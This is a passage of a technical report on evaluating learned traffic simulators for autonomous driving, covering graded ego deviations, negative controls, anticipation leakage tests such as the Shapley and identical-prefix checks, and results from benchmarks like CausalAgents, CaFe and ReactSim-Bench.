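A single deviation can show that agents react, but not whether they react more when the situation is more serious. For that, the tester varies the size of the deviation, the *dose*, and plots the response against it. In the merge, the ego vehicle's speed can serve as the dose. The table gives the steady braking a follower needs if it reacts after one second, along with invented yielding rates for human drivers and a traffic model:

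| Ego speed | Braking needed | Humans yield | Model yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 km/h | 0.1 m/s² | 20% | 55% |
| 70 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 40% | 55% |
| 65 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 65% | 55% |
| 60 km/h | 3.5 m/s² | 95% | 55% |

Humans and model both yield 55% of the time on average, so a test that pooled the four speeds would find nothing wrong. In fact the model yields far too often to a harmless merge and far too rarely to a dangerous one. Separate scores for over-reaction and under-reaction keep these errors from cancelling:

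$$O=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\max(0,\,p_k-q_k),\qquad U=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\max(0,\,q_k-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the model's rate at dose $k$, $q_k$ is the human rate and $K$ is the number of doses. Here both scores are 12.5 points. Sampling noise will make both slightly positive even for a perfect model, so small values mean little.

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, used something close to graded deviations, although they were testing the ego vehicle's policy. In a simulated motorway merge, they made each surrounding vehicle in turn accelerate at −2, 0 or +2 m/s², regardless of what the other vehicles did. They then measured how far each of the other vehicles ended up from where it would otherwise have been.

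Their runs lasted one second. In that time, an acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a car only 1 m from where it would otherwise have been and changes its speed by 2 m/s, so the other vehicles had little to react to and little time to react. Their results also show that the size of a response isn't enough to judge whether it is correct. The learned policy responded to every vehicle around it, yet after training it still collided in 48% of episodes.

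### Negative controls

One of Hart and Knoll's simulated cars followed the IDM, which responds only to the vehicle ahead, and had no vehicle ahead of it. As expected, its motion stayed the same when they changed the other vehicles. An agent that the deviation cannot affect is a *negative control*. If such agents behave differently in the deviation runs, part of the target's apparent reaction may come from a general disturbance of the scene.

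The tester should not use the model's own estimate of relevance to choose them. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) explains why, using the example of planning software that gives each object a relevance score and hides the low-scoring ones from the planner. Deleting those objects cannot change the plan, so the software would pass the test even if its scores were wrong. The paper proposes deleting objects that are stationary and well clear of the vehicle's corridor, whatever their score.

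Parked cars are weak negative controls because almost any model will leave them parked. Moving vehicles behind a barrier, or on a road that doesn't meet the ego vehicle's road, are more informative. A car two places behind the target is unsuitable because, if the target brakes, that car may also have to brake before the rollout ends.

The tester should set a margin in advance, say 2 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the change to lie inside it. Finding no statistically significant change is not enough to pass, since a test with very few scenes would rarely detect one. With 400 scenes and a standard deviation of 0.10 between scene-level differences, the interval extends about 1 point either way, which is narrow enough.

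### CausalAgents

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo (2022) applied a related idea to motion prediction on a large scale in *Causal Agents*. They asked people to watch 20-second scenes from the Waymo dataset and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the ego vehicle's place. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them marked it, because the team wanted to be confident that the rest were irrelevant. On average, 13% of road users were causal. Only one person had marked 24% of these.

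The team then deleted road users from the scenes and had prediction models forecast the ego vehicle's path again. Deleting the non-causal ones shouldn't change what the ego driver does, so the recorded path remained the right answer. They measured the error as minADE over six predicted paths and averaged the absolute change over scenes. Across six versions of three models, the results were:

| Road users deleted | Mean absolute change in error |
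|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |
| As many non-causal as there were causal | 0.051 m |

Deleting all non-causal road users changed the error by 25% to 38%, depending on the model. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that the models relied on irrelevant road users. The models sometimes seemed to use parked or distant cars to infer where the road was, although they were also given a map.

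The last row of the table suggests some caution. Most road users are non-causal, so deleting them all leaves an unusually empty scene. When the team deleted equal numbers of each, deleting causal road users had almost three times the effect of deleting non-causal ones, so the models could distinguish the two groups to some extent.

The method averages absolute changes in error so that improvements and deteriorations don't cancel. For the model MultiPath++, the average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because the predictions improved in 43% of scenes, but the average absolute change was 0.141 m. In traffic simulation, absolute values also make random variation look like an effect, so a tester who uses them should subtract the value obtained by comparing two control runs.

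CausalAgents tests open-loop predictions of the ego vehicle's path, not simulated traffic, and it changes which agents are present rather than what the ego vehicle does. Its labels identify the agents that influence the ego driver, whereas a paired test needs the agents that the ego vehicle influences. Schofield and colleagues argue that the influence is usually mutual. They used the labels to choose which agents to score, and found that forcing the ego vehicle onto its log changed TrafficBots' score by 0.042 for causal agents and 0.025 for the agents Waymo normally scores. But a car following the ego vehicle along a straight road has to react to it and would seldom be labeled causal, because the ego driver can mostly ignore the car behind.

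### Later work on the same labels

Other researchers have used the deletions to evaluate new prediction models, as in *Curb Your Attention* (2024). Jost and colleagues repeated them on two models, MTR and EDA. Deleting causal road users changed the error by 61.7% and 72.7%, and deleting non-causal ones by 12.7% and 17.0%. The gap is much clearer than in 2022, when the ranges for the two kinds of deletion largely overlapped. But Jost and colleagues used different models and only a fifth of the training data, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is progress.

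In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticised both the labels and the deletions. The labellers judged road users one at a time, but the test deletes them together. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both lets the car go. The labels also omit indirect effects, such as when a slow pedestrian holds up another pedestrian, who then holds up the ego agent.

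To measure the true effect of removing an agent, Rahimi and colleagues used a crowd simulator with a known rule for avoiding collisions. They removed one agent, reran the scene, and measured how far the ego agent's path moved. They then compared this change with the predictions of six models. The models' errors were 7 to 23 times larger for agents that directly affected the ego agent than for agents that didn't affect it. The model they examined most closely generally underestimated the effects.

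They took the small errors for irrelevant agents as evidence that models are already partly robust to them. But a model that ignored every other agent would also make no error on irrelevant ones. A paired test that relies only on negative controls has the same weakness, since log replay passes all of them.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the labels to build a harder test. They trained models on scenes with fewer non-causal road users, then deleted the non-causal road users from the 15% of scenes that had the most and tested the models on those scenes. On average, minADE was 24% higher than on scenes like those in training. With a random split, the gap was below 1%.

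The comparison isn't paired, however, because the two sets contain different scenes. One of the models had only the ego vehicle's past path as input, so deleting other road users couldn't affect it, yet its error still rose by 6%. At least part of the 24% must therefore come from harder scenes. Running the same test scenes with and without the deletions would separate the two effects.

### An example with 400 scenes

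Here is an invented result. A tester imposes an early merge in 400 scenes, with 32 rollouts per scene in each condition. The target yields in 12% of control rollouts and 58% of deviation rollouts, so the average change $\bar d$ is 46 points. The scene-level differences $d_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.46\pm1.96\times\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{400}}=0.46\pm0.034$$

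or about 42.6 to 49.4 points. The agents clearly react to the merge.

The calculation treats the 400 scenes, rather than the 12,800 rollouts per condition, as independent samples. Treating every rollout as independent would ignore how much the scenes differ from one another and give a margin of about 1 point instead of 3.4. Running unlimited rollouts of the same scenes would reduce the margin only to about 3.3 points, because the differences between scenes would remain. Using four times as many scenes would halve the 3.4-point margin.

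The scenes may not be independent either. Roelofs and colleagues explain that Waymo cuts its nine-second scenes from 20-second recordings, so the scenes overlap. If the 400 scenes were 200 pairs of near-duplicates, the margin would be 4.9 points. The tester can avoid the overlap by taking only one scene from each recording.

If an experiment found that human drivers yield to this merge 40% of the time, the agents' rate of 58% would be 18 points higher. The interval of 42.6 to 49.4 is for the change from the control, so it can't be used to test whether that excess is real. If the yielding rates under the deviation also have a standard deviation of 0.35 between scenes, the 58% has a margin of error of 3.4 points. A human rate based on 96 drivers, each facing the merge once, has a margin of about 10 points. Combining the two margins gives an excess of roughly 8 to 28 points, so the agents yield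 too often.

The control run reproduces the recorded situation, so comparing it with the log can help locate the fault. If about 48 of the 400 recorded followers slowed down, the agents' 12% rate in the control is right, and the excess comes from their response to the merge. If only eight did, the agents already slow down 10 percentage points too often in the control, and the merge accounts for only part of the problem.

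An average of 46 points can also include scenes where the agents don't react. If the merge had the same effect everywhere, chance would give the scene-level differences a standard deviation of about 0.10. The observed standard deviation is 0.35, so the agents react much more strongly in some scenes than in others. The tester should compare the differences with the gap and closing speed in each scene. If the agents yield mostly where the gap is wide, their fault is more dangerous than the average suggests.

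### What a report must state

Another tester should be able to repeat the test and judge the result from the report. It should state:

- the trained model, the number of trained copies, the replanning interval and any settings that affect how random its choices are
- the rule for selecting scenes and targets, the number of scenes and separate recordings, and how many scenes the tester rejected and why
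- the type, starting time and size of the deviation, the limits that make it drivable, its distance from the log's support, and the braking it demands
- what controlled the ego vehicle in each condition
- the number of rollouts per scene and the treatment of random seeds
- the definition of each measure, including thresholds, and whether the tester fixed them before seeing any results
- the results for the control and the deviation as well as the difference, with intervals calculated over scenes
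- over-reaction and under-reaction at each dose
- the rule for choosing negative controls, the margin, and how much they changed
- the human reference, where it came from and how uncertain it is
- any rollouts the tester left out, such as those in which the target crashed before the deviation began

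## Checking that agents do not react to the ego vehicle's future

In a paired test, surrounding agents sometimes react to the ego vehicle's deviation before it starts. For example, the car behind may brake for a merge that hasn't begun. This fault, called *anticipation leakage*, can happen because the model receives information about where the ego vehicle will go.

Anticipation leakage can make driving software look safer than it is. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to merge at 70 km/h, 10 m ahead of a follower travelling at 80 km/h. If the follower starts braking at 2 m/s² two seconds before the merge, then when the ego vehicle enters its lane, the follower will be travelling at about 66 km/h and will be 4 m further back than if it had not braked. The ego vehicle will then be the faster of the two, so there will be no conflict to test.

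### Forecasts that receive the ego plan

Driving software often has to choose between plans, and the best choice depends on how others would respond to each. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) built a model to answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", a task they called *conditional behaviour prediction*. The model receives the scene so far and one vehicle's entire future path, and forecasts the next 15 seconds for the vehicles around it.

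In training, Tolstaya and colleagues picked a random vehicle in each scene and, in 95% of cases, gave the model the path that vehicle went on to take in the log. This reduced the average forecast error for the other vehicles by about 10%.

They also used the model to score how closely two road users' futures are linked, by comparing the forecast for one with and without the other's path. The score helps find interactive scenes in a large log and decide which vehicles should get the most computation. It is symmetric, so it doesn't show which car influences the other, but neither use strictly requires that.

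Planning requires knowing which car influences which. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars slowing side by side at a junction because a traffic light has changed. Given one car's path, their model forecasts that the other will slow too, and they acknowledge that the model can't distinguish correlation from causation. A planner that used this model to evaluate braking could predict that its own braking would slow the car in the next lane.

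### Why the whole path acts as a warning

A recorded ego path depends partly on what other drivers did. Suppose half of all followers ease off in the second before a possible merge, for reasons unrelated to the merge. Ego drivers watch for this, and merge ahead of 90% of the followers who ease off and 10% of those who don't. The follower will then have eased off beforehand in 90% of the recordings that contain a merge.

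A model that receives the whole ego path will learn this figure. When a developer imposes a merge, 90% of the model's simulated followers will ease off a second before it. The correct figure is 50%, because the ego vehicle hasn't done anything yet. There is no hidden common cause in this example, because the log shows the follower easing off. The error comes entirely from using a later event to predict an earlier one.

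In general, let $a_t$ be the ego action at step $t$, $r_t$ what the others do, and $H$ the history. If the log contains every common cause, the two forecasts are

$$p(r_{1:T}\mid H,\mathrm{do}(a_{1:T}))=\prod_{t}q(r_t\mid H,a_{<t},r_{<t})$$

$$p(r_{1:T}\mid H,a_{1:T})\;\propto\;\prod_{t}q(r_t\mid H,a_{<t},r_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid H,a_{<t},r_{<t})$$

Here $q$ describes how others respond to what has happened so far, and $\pi$ is the probability that a logged ego driver would have taken the next step of the plan. The extra factor $\pi$ gives more weight to futures in which a human driver would have followed the plan. For a forced merge, those are mostly futures in which the follower made room. The two forecasts agree only if the ego driver's choices carried no information about what the others had done since the start.

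### Two cars and a crossing point

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates the difference with two simulated cars whose paths cross. Each starts 15 m from the crossing point, the "human" car at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. Normally both follow a version of the IDM with random variations in acceleration, and the car that would take longer to reach the crossing gives way. At the start this is the robot car, which is 3 seconds away, while the human car is 1.9 seconds away.

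The robot car now receives an aggressive plan to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. It will arrive after 1.75 seconds. The human car would arrive after 1.88 seconds if it held its speed, so one of them has to yield.

For the *interventional* forecast, Tang and colleagues made the robot car carry out the plan many times and recorded what the human car did. For the *conditional* forecast, they weighted each run by how likely an IDM-driven robot car would have been to follow that plan, given the human car's behaviour. This method is called likelihood weighting, and the weight is the factor $\pi$ in the formula above.

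In the conditional forecast, the human car always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carries out the plan, the human car sometimes doesn't yield, and when it does, it starts slowing much later. If the human car holds 8 m/s, it takes 0.75 seconds for the robot car to become the one due to arrive first. Until then, the human car has the right of way and no reason to brake for the robot car. It slows earlier in the conditional forecast because an IDM-driven robot car would rarely accelerate like this towards a human car that kept coming.

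A formula with a lot of added noise controls the human car, so the example isn't evidence of how often real people would fail to yield. But Tang and colleagues wrote the formula, so there is no doubt which forecast is right.

They explain the result with two causal graphs, each with a node for every car at every time step. In the graph for ordinary traffic, arrows run from both cars at one step to both cars at the next. The human car's speed at step 1 affects the robot car's speed at step 2, so the robot car's speed at step 2 is evidence about the human car at step 1. In the graph for an executed plan, the robot car's nodes have no incoming arrows, because the plan alone sets its motion. The arrows from the robot car to the human car remain, so the human car can still react, but only to what the robot car has already done.

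### Why accuracy on logs rewards the leak

A log contains only the paths that ego drivers chose while watching the other road users. Those paths are good evidence of what the others did, so a model that uses them will tend to predict the log better. Tang and colleagues argue that a conditional model will always beat an interventional one if accuracy on a log is the only criterion.

Seff and colleagues used a single model, MotionLM, to measure the advantage of seeing another agent's future path. Revealing that agent's recorded path one step at a time raised an accuracy score by 3.7% over predictions that used no future path, and revealing the whole path at the outset raised it by 8.2%. They attribute the better score largely to predictions that would make no sense as reactions.

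In their example, an automated car has stopped behind another car and evaluates a plan to drive forward into the space that car occupies. In the log, a waiting car moves off because the car ahead has done so. A model given the plan in advance therefore predicts that the car ahead will move, and the plan looks safe. If the automated car carried out the plan, it would hit the car ahead.

### The Shapley test

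Tang and colleagues also designed a test that can find the leak without inspecting a model's internals. It measures how much predictions for one period improve when the model is also given later parts of the ego path.

They cut a six-second ego path into three two-second segments and score only the predictions for the first two seconds. Then they replace some of the segments with samples from a separate forecast of the ego vehicle and see how much accuracy is lost. A segment's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain, is its average contribution over all combinations of the other segments. With three segments,

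$$\phi_j=\tfrac13\big[\nu(\{j\})-\nu(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\sum_{k\neq j}\big[\nu(\{j,k\})-\nu(\{k\})\big]+\tfrac13\big[\nu(N)-\nu(N\setminus\{j\})\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all three and $\nu(S)$ is the accuracy when only the segments in $S$ come from the real path. If later ego motion has no influence on earlier predictions, the second and third segments should have values close to zero.

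They applied the test to a prediction model called Trajectron++ on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. When it makes a prediction, Trajectron++ uses the ego path in two ways. It reads the path step by step as it generates the forecast, which is harmless. It also condenses the whole path into a summary that influences the forecast from the beginning, so late ego motion can affect early predictions. Tang and colleagues ran the test with and without this summary, and obtained these values for final displacement error, the error in position at the end of the scored period:

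| Segment of the ego path | Original model | Summary masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2–4 s | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 s | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

In the original model, about 40% of the total gain came from ego motion that hadn't happened yet. The gain from each later segment was only about a centimetre on average, but it varied widely between cases. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small share of traffic.

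Without this test, the leaky model could have seemed better than the masked one. It improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4% over a version that received no ego path, while the masked model improved it by 4.8%. But on best-of-six displacement errors, the two models tied on average displacement, and the masked model was slightly better on final displacement. Whether a leak improves a model's leaderboard ranking may therefore depend on the accuracy measure.

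The test measures accuracy, so it can miss a leak that improves some predictions and worsens others, because these effects may average out. It also can't detect a leak within the first segment, such as a reaction at 0.5 seconds to ego motion at 1.5 seconds. The result also depends on the replacement segments. Tang and colleagues suggest that a public benchmark should take them from a transparent motion planner rather than a black-box model.

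### Leaks from instructed agents

Some newer simulators let a developer steer selected agents with text, such as an instruction for one car to cut in late ahead of another. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) found in *CaFe* that these instructions can also influence cars that never received them. In some designs, every agent has access to the text for the whole scene. In others, each agent has its own text but also has access to the other agents' planned motion, which their instructions have already influenced.

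An early reaction can look perfectly realistic, so Tung and colleagues compare two runs. In the first, the instructed agents follow their instructions. In the second, those agents replay exactly the motion they produced in the first run, but without the instructions, and the simulator uses the same random draws. The other agents see identical motion both times, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the instructions. The table gives the share of moving, uninstructed agents within 30 m whose positions differed by more than 0.5 m:

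| Information available to agents | Affected after 4 s | Affected after 8 s | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's instructions | 69.2% | 82.7% | 0.7651 |
| Others' planned motion | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.7628 |
| ECoSim, an existing simulator | 7.1% | 22.6% | 0.7685 |
| Others' past motion only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7475 |
| CaFe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7631 |

The first two rows measure reproductions of published designs that Tung and colleagues built on their own base model, not the original systems. Still, the realism score doesn't detect the problem, since the design that affected 82.7% of agents scored slightly higher than CaFe, which affected none.

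CaFe prevents the leak by running its model twice whenever it plans. One pass plans each agent's motion using that agent's own instruction. The other pass receives no instructions and predicts everyone's future motion from their motion so far. Agents use only these predictions to account for one another. This rules out the leak by design, so the 0.0% mainly confirms that the software implements the design correctly. Agents followed 40.8% of their instructions, compared with 40.9% in the version that shared planned motion.

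Tung and colleagues let agents use a car's executed motion, such as slowing or lining up for a turn, but not its unexecuted plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) gives a predictor the ego vehicle's whole planned trajectory, on the grounds that real drivers anticipate. That is a reasonable argument for giving agents some access to the future, but drivers base their expectations on what they have seen, and those expectations can be wrong. The plan contains what will actually happen, including manoeuvres nobody would have expected.

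If a simulator attaches a destination or planned route to the ego vehicle, a tester could use the same replay method to run one ego path with and without that information and compare how the surrounding agents behave. Tung and colleagues tested only text instructions.

### The identical-prefix check

A simpler check needs only two ego paths, $a$ and $a'$, that are identical until time $t$ and differ afterwards. Before $t$, the surrounding agents must have the same distribution of responses:

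$$a_{1:t}=a'_{1:t}\;\Rightarrow\;P(r_{1:t}\mid H,\mathrm{do}(a))=P(r_{1:t}\mid H,\mathrm{do}(a'))$$

In the running example, the ego vehicle approaches the end of the merging lane in the same way in both runs, then merges in one and waits in the other. If followers brake before $t$ more often in the runs with the merge, they are reacting to the ego vehicle's future.

Using the same random seed in both runs is very helpful here, even though it doesn't keep rollouts aligned once the ego paths differ. Until $t$, a model without a leak receives the same inputs and random draws in both runs, so its agents should move identically apart from rounding errors. A single clear difference shows that something is wrong. If the tester can't control the random draws, they can instead run many rollouts and compare braking rates before $t$, with a margin set in advance as for negative controls.

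Tung and colleagues ran a related comparison in which all agents moved freely. They changed one car's instruction and recorded which car first departed from its path in the uninstructed run. The responding car departed before the instructed one in 2.6% of rollouts in the version that shared planned motion, and never in CaFe. The replay test found many more affected agents, partly because it also counts leaks that change a reaction after the manoeuvre has begun.

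The ego paths have to be identical in every quantity the model receives, including indicators and any destination. Speed is easy to get wrong, because if the software calculates the speed at $t$ from the positions just before and just after it, the input contains information about the future.

The order of updates also determines how soon an agent can legitimately respond. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues move the ego vehicle first, so the agents can respond to its new position within the same tenth of a second, including in the step where the ego paths separate. In a simulator that moves the ego vehicle and the agents simultaneously, a response in that step would mean that information about the ego vehicle's future had leaked to the agents.

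Testing one value of $t$ is not enough, because a leak can begin after the agents have started reacting. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates both an attacking car and the ego vehicle's response. The method keeps the ego vehicle on its original course until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. An attack by a braking car ahead counts as observable when the car decelerates at more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. But the method then uses the attacker's entire remaining path to calculate the response, so Zeng and colleagues also check whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use that path, would avoid a crash.

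A tester can look for such late leaks by letting the ego paths separate again after the merge. For example, the ego vehicle might merge identically in two runs, then hold its speed in one and brake a second later in the other. During that second, followers shouldn't brake harder in the run where the ego vehicle is about to brake.

Models that simulate one step at a time should pass easily. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025), the ego vehicle follows its plan while each surrounding vehicle responds only to the previous state of the scene. *INTERACT* (2026) uses the step-by-step structure of SMART to obtain forecasts for a given ego plan without retraining the model. The check is still worth running on such models, because a mistake in preparing the inputs can include the ego vehicle's future in them.

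### What a pass leaves open

Log replay passes the identical-prefix check because its agents never respond to the ego vehicle. A model with the hidden-cause error from the courteous-driver example also passes, because its followers wait for the cut-in before braking, even though they then brake 87.5% of the time instead of 57.5%.

Tang and colleagues consider correct time order only a basic requirement. A planner may query a model with any path, including paths unlike those in the training data, so they recommend a separate mechanism to detect queries with unfamiliar paths.

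In *CaFe*, Tung and colleagues tested a version with no leak, whose agents used only others' past motion. When they replayed the instructed car's motion, the responding car hit it in 9.8% of rollouts, compared with 5.8% for CaFe. CaFe also had no access to private plans but, unlike the other version, it predicted what other cars would probably do next.

The check also misses information that leaks from the log rather than from the imposed ego path. Some simulators assign each surrounding vehicle a route in advance. If the route comes from the log, it may reflect how that driver responded to the recorded ego vehicle, perhaps by changing lanes to make room. Both runs would use the same route, so comparing them would not reveal the leak.

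### How replanning makes reactions late

Agents that plan only from past motion can instead react too late if they observe the scene too rarely. CaFe, for instance, plans eight seconds ahead, carries out the first second and then replans, so a following vehicle can take up to a second to begin responding to a cut-in.

In *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*, Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, an open-loop model that generates every vehicle's whole future at once. When they controlled one car separately and slowed it down, replanning ten times a second reduced the collision rate from 5.2% to 1.4%.

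The same model may look well coordinated when it also controls the ego vehicle. As Zhang and colleagues explain, its prediction of the ego vehicle is then certain to come true, so it can plan the motion of the ego vehicle and the agents in advance to avoid a collision. When external software controls the ego vehicle instead, that prediction may be wrong, and the agents continue to act on it until they next replan. An agent that appears to react early under joint control can therefore appear to react late in an actual test.

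Agents should take some time to react. Seff and colleagues cite evidence that unimpaired drivers generally need at least half a second to release the accelerator after the vehicle ahead brakes, and they use this to justify letting agents observe one another twice a second. But an agent's delay then depends on when in the half-second replanning cycle the ego vehicle deviates, so some agents will respond faster than a person could.

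A tester should therefore start the deviation at several points in the replanning cycle. If the agents replan every second, it could begin 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 seconds after an observation. The tester can record when the agents' behaviour first differs between the two runs. If that always happens at the next replanning step, the simulator's replanning schedule is determining the reaction time, and a test with a single starting point could make the same model seem either quick or dangerously slow to react, depending on the point chosen.

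## What tests of simulated road users have found

Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *SimNet*, put a stationary car in front of a moving one and simulated the next five seconds. Their traffic model, trained on 1,000 hours of logs, avoided a crash in 97% of scenes, while a car that replayed its log always crashed. A model trained on 100 hours did equally well, although its cars ended up slightly further from their recorded positions (3.19 m after five seconds, against 2.99 m). Cars often stop behind other cars in ordinary logs, so this test closely resembled situations in the training data. Newer tests make the ego vehicle perform harder manoeuvres, and learned agents still crash in a fair number of them.

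### How ReactSim-Bench imposes a deviation

Zhang and colleagues released ReactSim-Bench in June 2026. It has 2,636 nuPlan scenes, each with one second of history and eight seconds of simulation. In every scene the ego vehicle follows a fixed path that differs from the log, and the traffic model controls the other road users. In 937 scenes the ego vehicle roughly follows its recorded route but with different timing. In 900 it takes a different lateral position, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it goes in a different direction.

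Drawing thousands of such paths by hand would have taken too long, so the team generated them:

1. They picked logged scenes in which other vehicles were near enough to the ego vehicle to interact with it.
2. They ran Diffusion Planner, a driving model that learned from human driving, 16 times per scene. They withheld its route and made its choices more random, so that it would produce a variety of paths.
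3. Automatic filters removed paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, broke limits on vehicle motion, hardly affected anyone, or ran into a stationary or slow vehicle.
4. People inspected the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

If the surrounding agents replay the log, at least one collides with the ego vehicle in 83% of these scenes, and the time to collision falls below half a second in 98%. The benchmark therefore hardly tests for unnecessary braking. The ego paths also come from a model that imitates people, so they are probably closer to ordinary driving than the mistakes of faulty software would be.

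### Which collisions count against an agent

Zhang and colleagues mainly measure how many surrounding vehicles per scene are at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. They judge fault at the moment of first contact, and ignore the collision if the surrounding vehicle has stopped or if the ego vehicle hit it from behind. Otherwise the surrounding vehicle is at fault if its front bumper touches the ego vehicle, if the ego vehicle has stopped, or if the surrounding vehicle has left the road.

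This rule is sensible when the ego vehicle can't brake, because agents shouldn't get the blame when it drives into the back of them. But the rule doesn't account for whether the agent had time to react. Under it, a human driver would get the blame for a crash in the earlier example of a merge at 50 km/h, 10 m ahead of a follower at 80 km/h, though nobody with normal reactions could have avoided it. The people who checked the paths were supposed to keep only avoidable conflicts, but they judged this by eye, with speeds and times to collision on the screen.

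The rule also leaves out some bad behaviour. If a simulated car ahead of the ego vehicle brakes to a halt for no reason and the ego vehicle runs into it, the collision doesn't count.

### Results for six models

Zhang and colleagues trained all six models on the same nuPlan data. MTR was designed for open-loop forecasting. CTG and VBD are diffusion models, which turn random noise into paths. SMART, TrajTok and CATK build paths from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, and CATK is SMART with further closed-loop training.

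They tested each model under two protocols. In the reactive protocol, the ego vehicle follows its imposed path. In the realism protocol, the model drives the ego vehicle along with everyone else, as in Waymo's competition, and the results are compared with the log:

| Traffic model | At-fault collisions per scene, reactive protocol | At-fault collisions per scene, realism protocol | Average displacement error, realism protocol |
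|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.9829 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.6195 | 0.2527 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 0.2276 | 0.0819 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.1457 | 0.0781 | 2.55 m |
| CATK | 0.1426 | 0.0095 | 0.80 m |
| SMART | 0.1419 | 0.0125 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.1407 | 0.0099 | 0.83 m |

All six models react. SMART, CATK and TrajTok have about 86% fewer at-fault collisions than log replay, while CTG has only 37% fewer. CTG's result may not apply to the original model, since the training settings describe the version tested here as a behaviour-cloning network.

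The four best models are too close to rank. Their rates correspond to about 371 collisions for TrajTok, 374 for SMART, 376 for CATK and 384 for MTR, and chance could easily produce such differences. TrajTok and the benchmark share several authors, but TrajTok's lead over SMART is only three collisions.

One of the team's examples closely resembles the merge in this report. The ego vehicle leaves a ramp earlier than in the log, and the car behind it on the main road has to yield. TrajTok's car slows in time. CATK's car slows too little and hits the ego vehicle, and CTG's car also hits it because it stays close to its recorded motion. In another scene, the ego vehicle goes in a different direction. VBD's car keeps to its recorded course and crashes, but SMART's car avoids the collision. A replayed car would fail in much the same way as the CTG and VBD cars.

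### Where the two rankings disagree

Of the six models, MTR has the worst displacement error and the lowest score for realistic motion, which measures how likely the recorded speeds and accelerations are under the model. CTG does better on both measures of similarity to the log. But when the ego vehicle deviates from the log, MTR has about as few collisions as SMART and fewer than a quarter as many as CTG. Choosing between MTR and CTG by similarity to the log would therefore favor CTG, even though it reacts much worse.

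Zhang and colleagues give SMART and CATK as a second example. CATK resembles the log slightly more than SMART does and performs slightly worse in the reactive protocol. The difference in the reactive protocol is two collisions in 2,636 scenes, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off.

The disagreement is smaller when collision rates are compared under both protocols. CTG has the most collisions in each, followed by VBD and then MTR, and only the order of the three models with the fewest collisions changes. A collision count from ordinary joint simulation would therefore have ranked these six models fairly well, but it would have been very misleading about how often they collide. SMART's rate is 11 times higher in the reactive protocol, and CATK's is 15 times higher.

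MTR also looks worse than SMART on near misses. The benchmark counts surrounding vehicles whose time to collision with an ego vehicle ahead of them falls below half a second, which is a gap of less than 1.4 m at a closing speed of 10 km/h. MTR averages 0.58 such vehicles per scene and SMART 0.40, so MTR's agents leave less room, even though they avoid contact about as often.

### Why the rise in collisions has more than one possible cause

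SMART's rise from 0.0125 to 0.1419 could come from the ego deviation, from the change in how the ego vehicle is controlled between the two protocols, or from both. The benchmark lacks the control runs that would separate the two effects.

For example, if SMART had 0.02 collisions per scene when the ego vehicle replayed its log under external control, that control would explain very little of the rise in collisions. Earlier results from Schofield and colleagues suggest that this is likely, since SMART's realism rarely suffered in such runs. They used Waymo scenes and didn't test the other five models, so how much of the rise external control explains for those models is unknown.

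Some of the remaining collisions may also have been unavoidable. Four models with two different designs all score between 0.141 and 0.146, which could mean that they share a weakness or that about one vehicle in every seven scenes cannot avoid a collision. At least one collision was avoidable, since TrajTok avoided it and CATK didn't. Counting the scenes in which every model crashes would help show how many collisions were unavoidable, as would running a simple driver with a one-second reaction time and a braking limit of 8 m/s² in every scene.

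### Few collisions are not the same as human responses

The benchmark has no human reference. It also measures collisions between surrounding agents, driving off the road, driving against traffic, and acceleration or steering beyond physical limits. Agents that braked smoothly to a halt at the start of every scene would do well on nearly all of these measures, and they could not be at fault in any collision after stopping.

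The fixed ego path makes this problem worse. Real driving software might abandon a merge if the follower didn't make room, and human drivers who close the gap often count on that. In ReactSim-Bench, the ego vehicle stays on its path either way. In the earlier example with courteous and assertive followers, 42.5% of real followers don't brake for a forced cut-in. A model that matched this figure would probably have more collisions than one in which every follower brakes, so the benchmark would rank the less accurate model first.

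For the same reason, a developer shouldn't read 0.14 as the number of collisions to expect when testing real software, which can brake too.

Some of SMART's agents might be avoiding crashes by braking harder than a car can, since 9.7% of the changes in speed between frames in its rollouts exceed 6 m/s². TrajTok has the same collision rate with only 3.2% of changes above that limit, which suggests that impossible braking isn't the main reason these models avoid crashes. Part of the excess may come from joining short fixed movements together. The simplest check would be to cap the agents' braking and count the collisions again.

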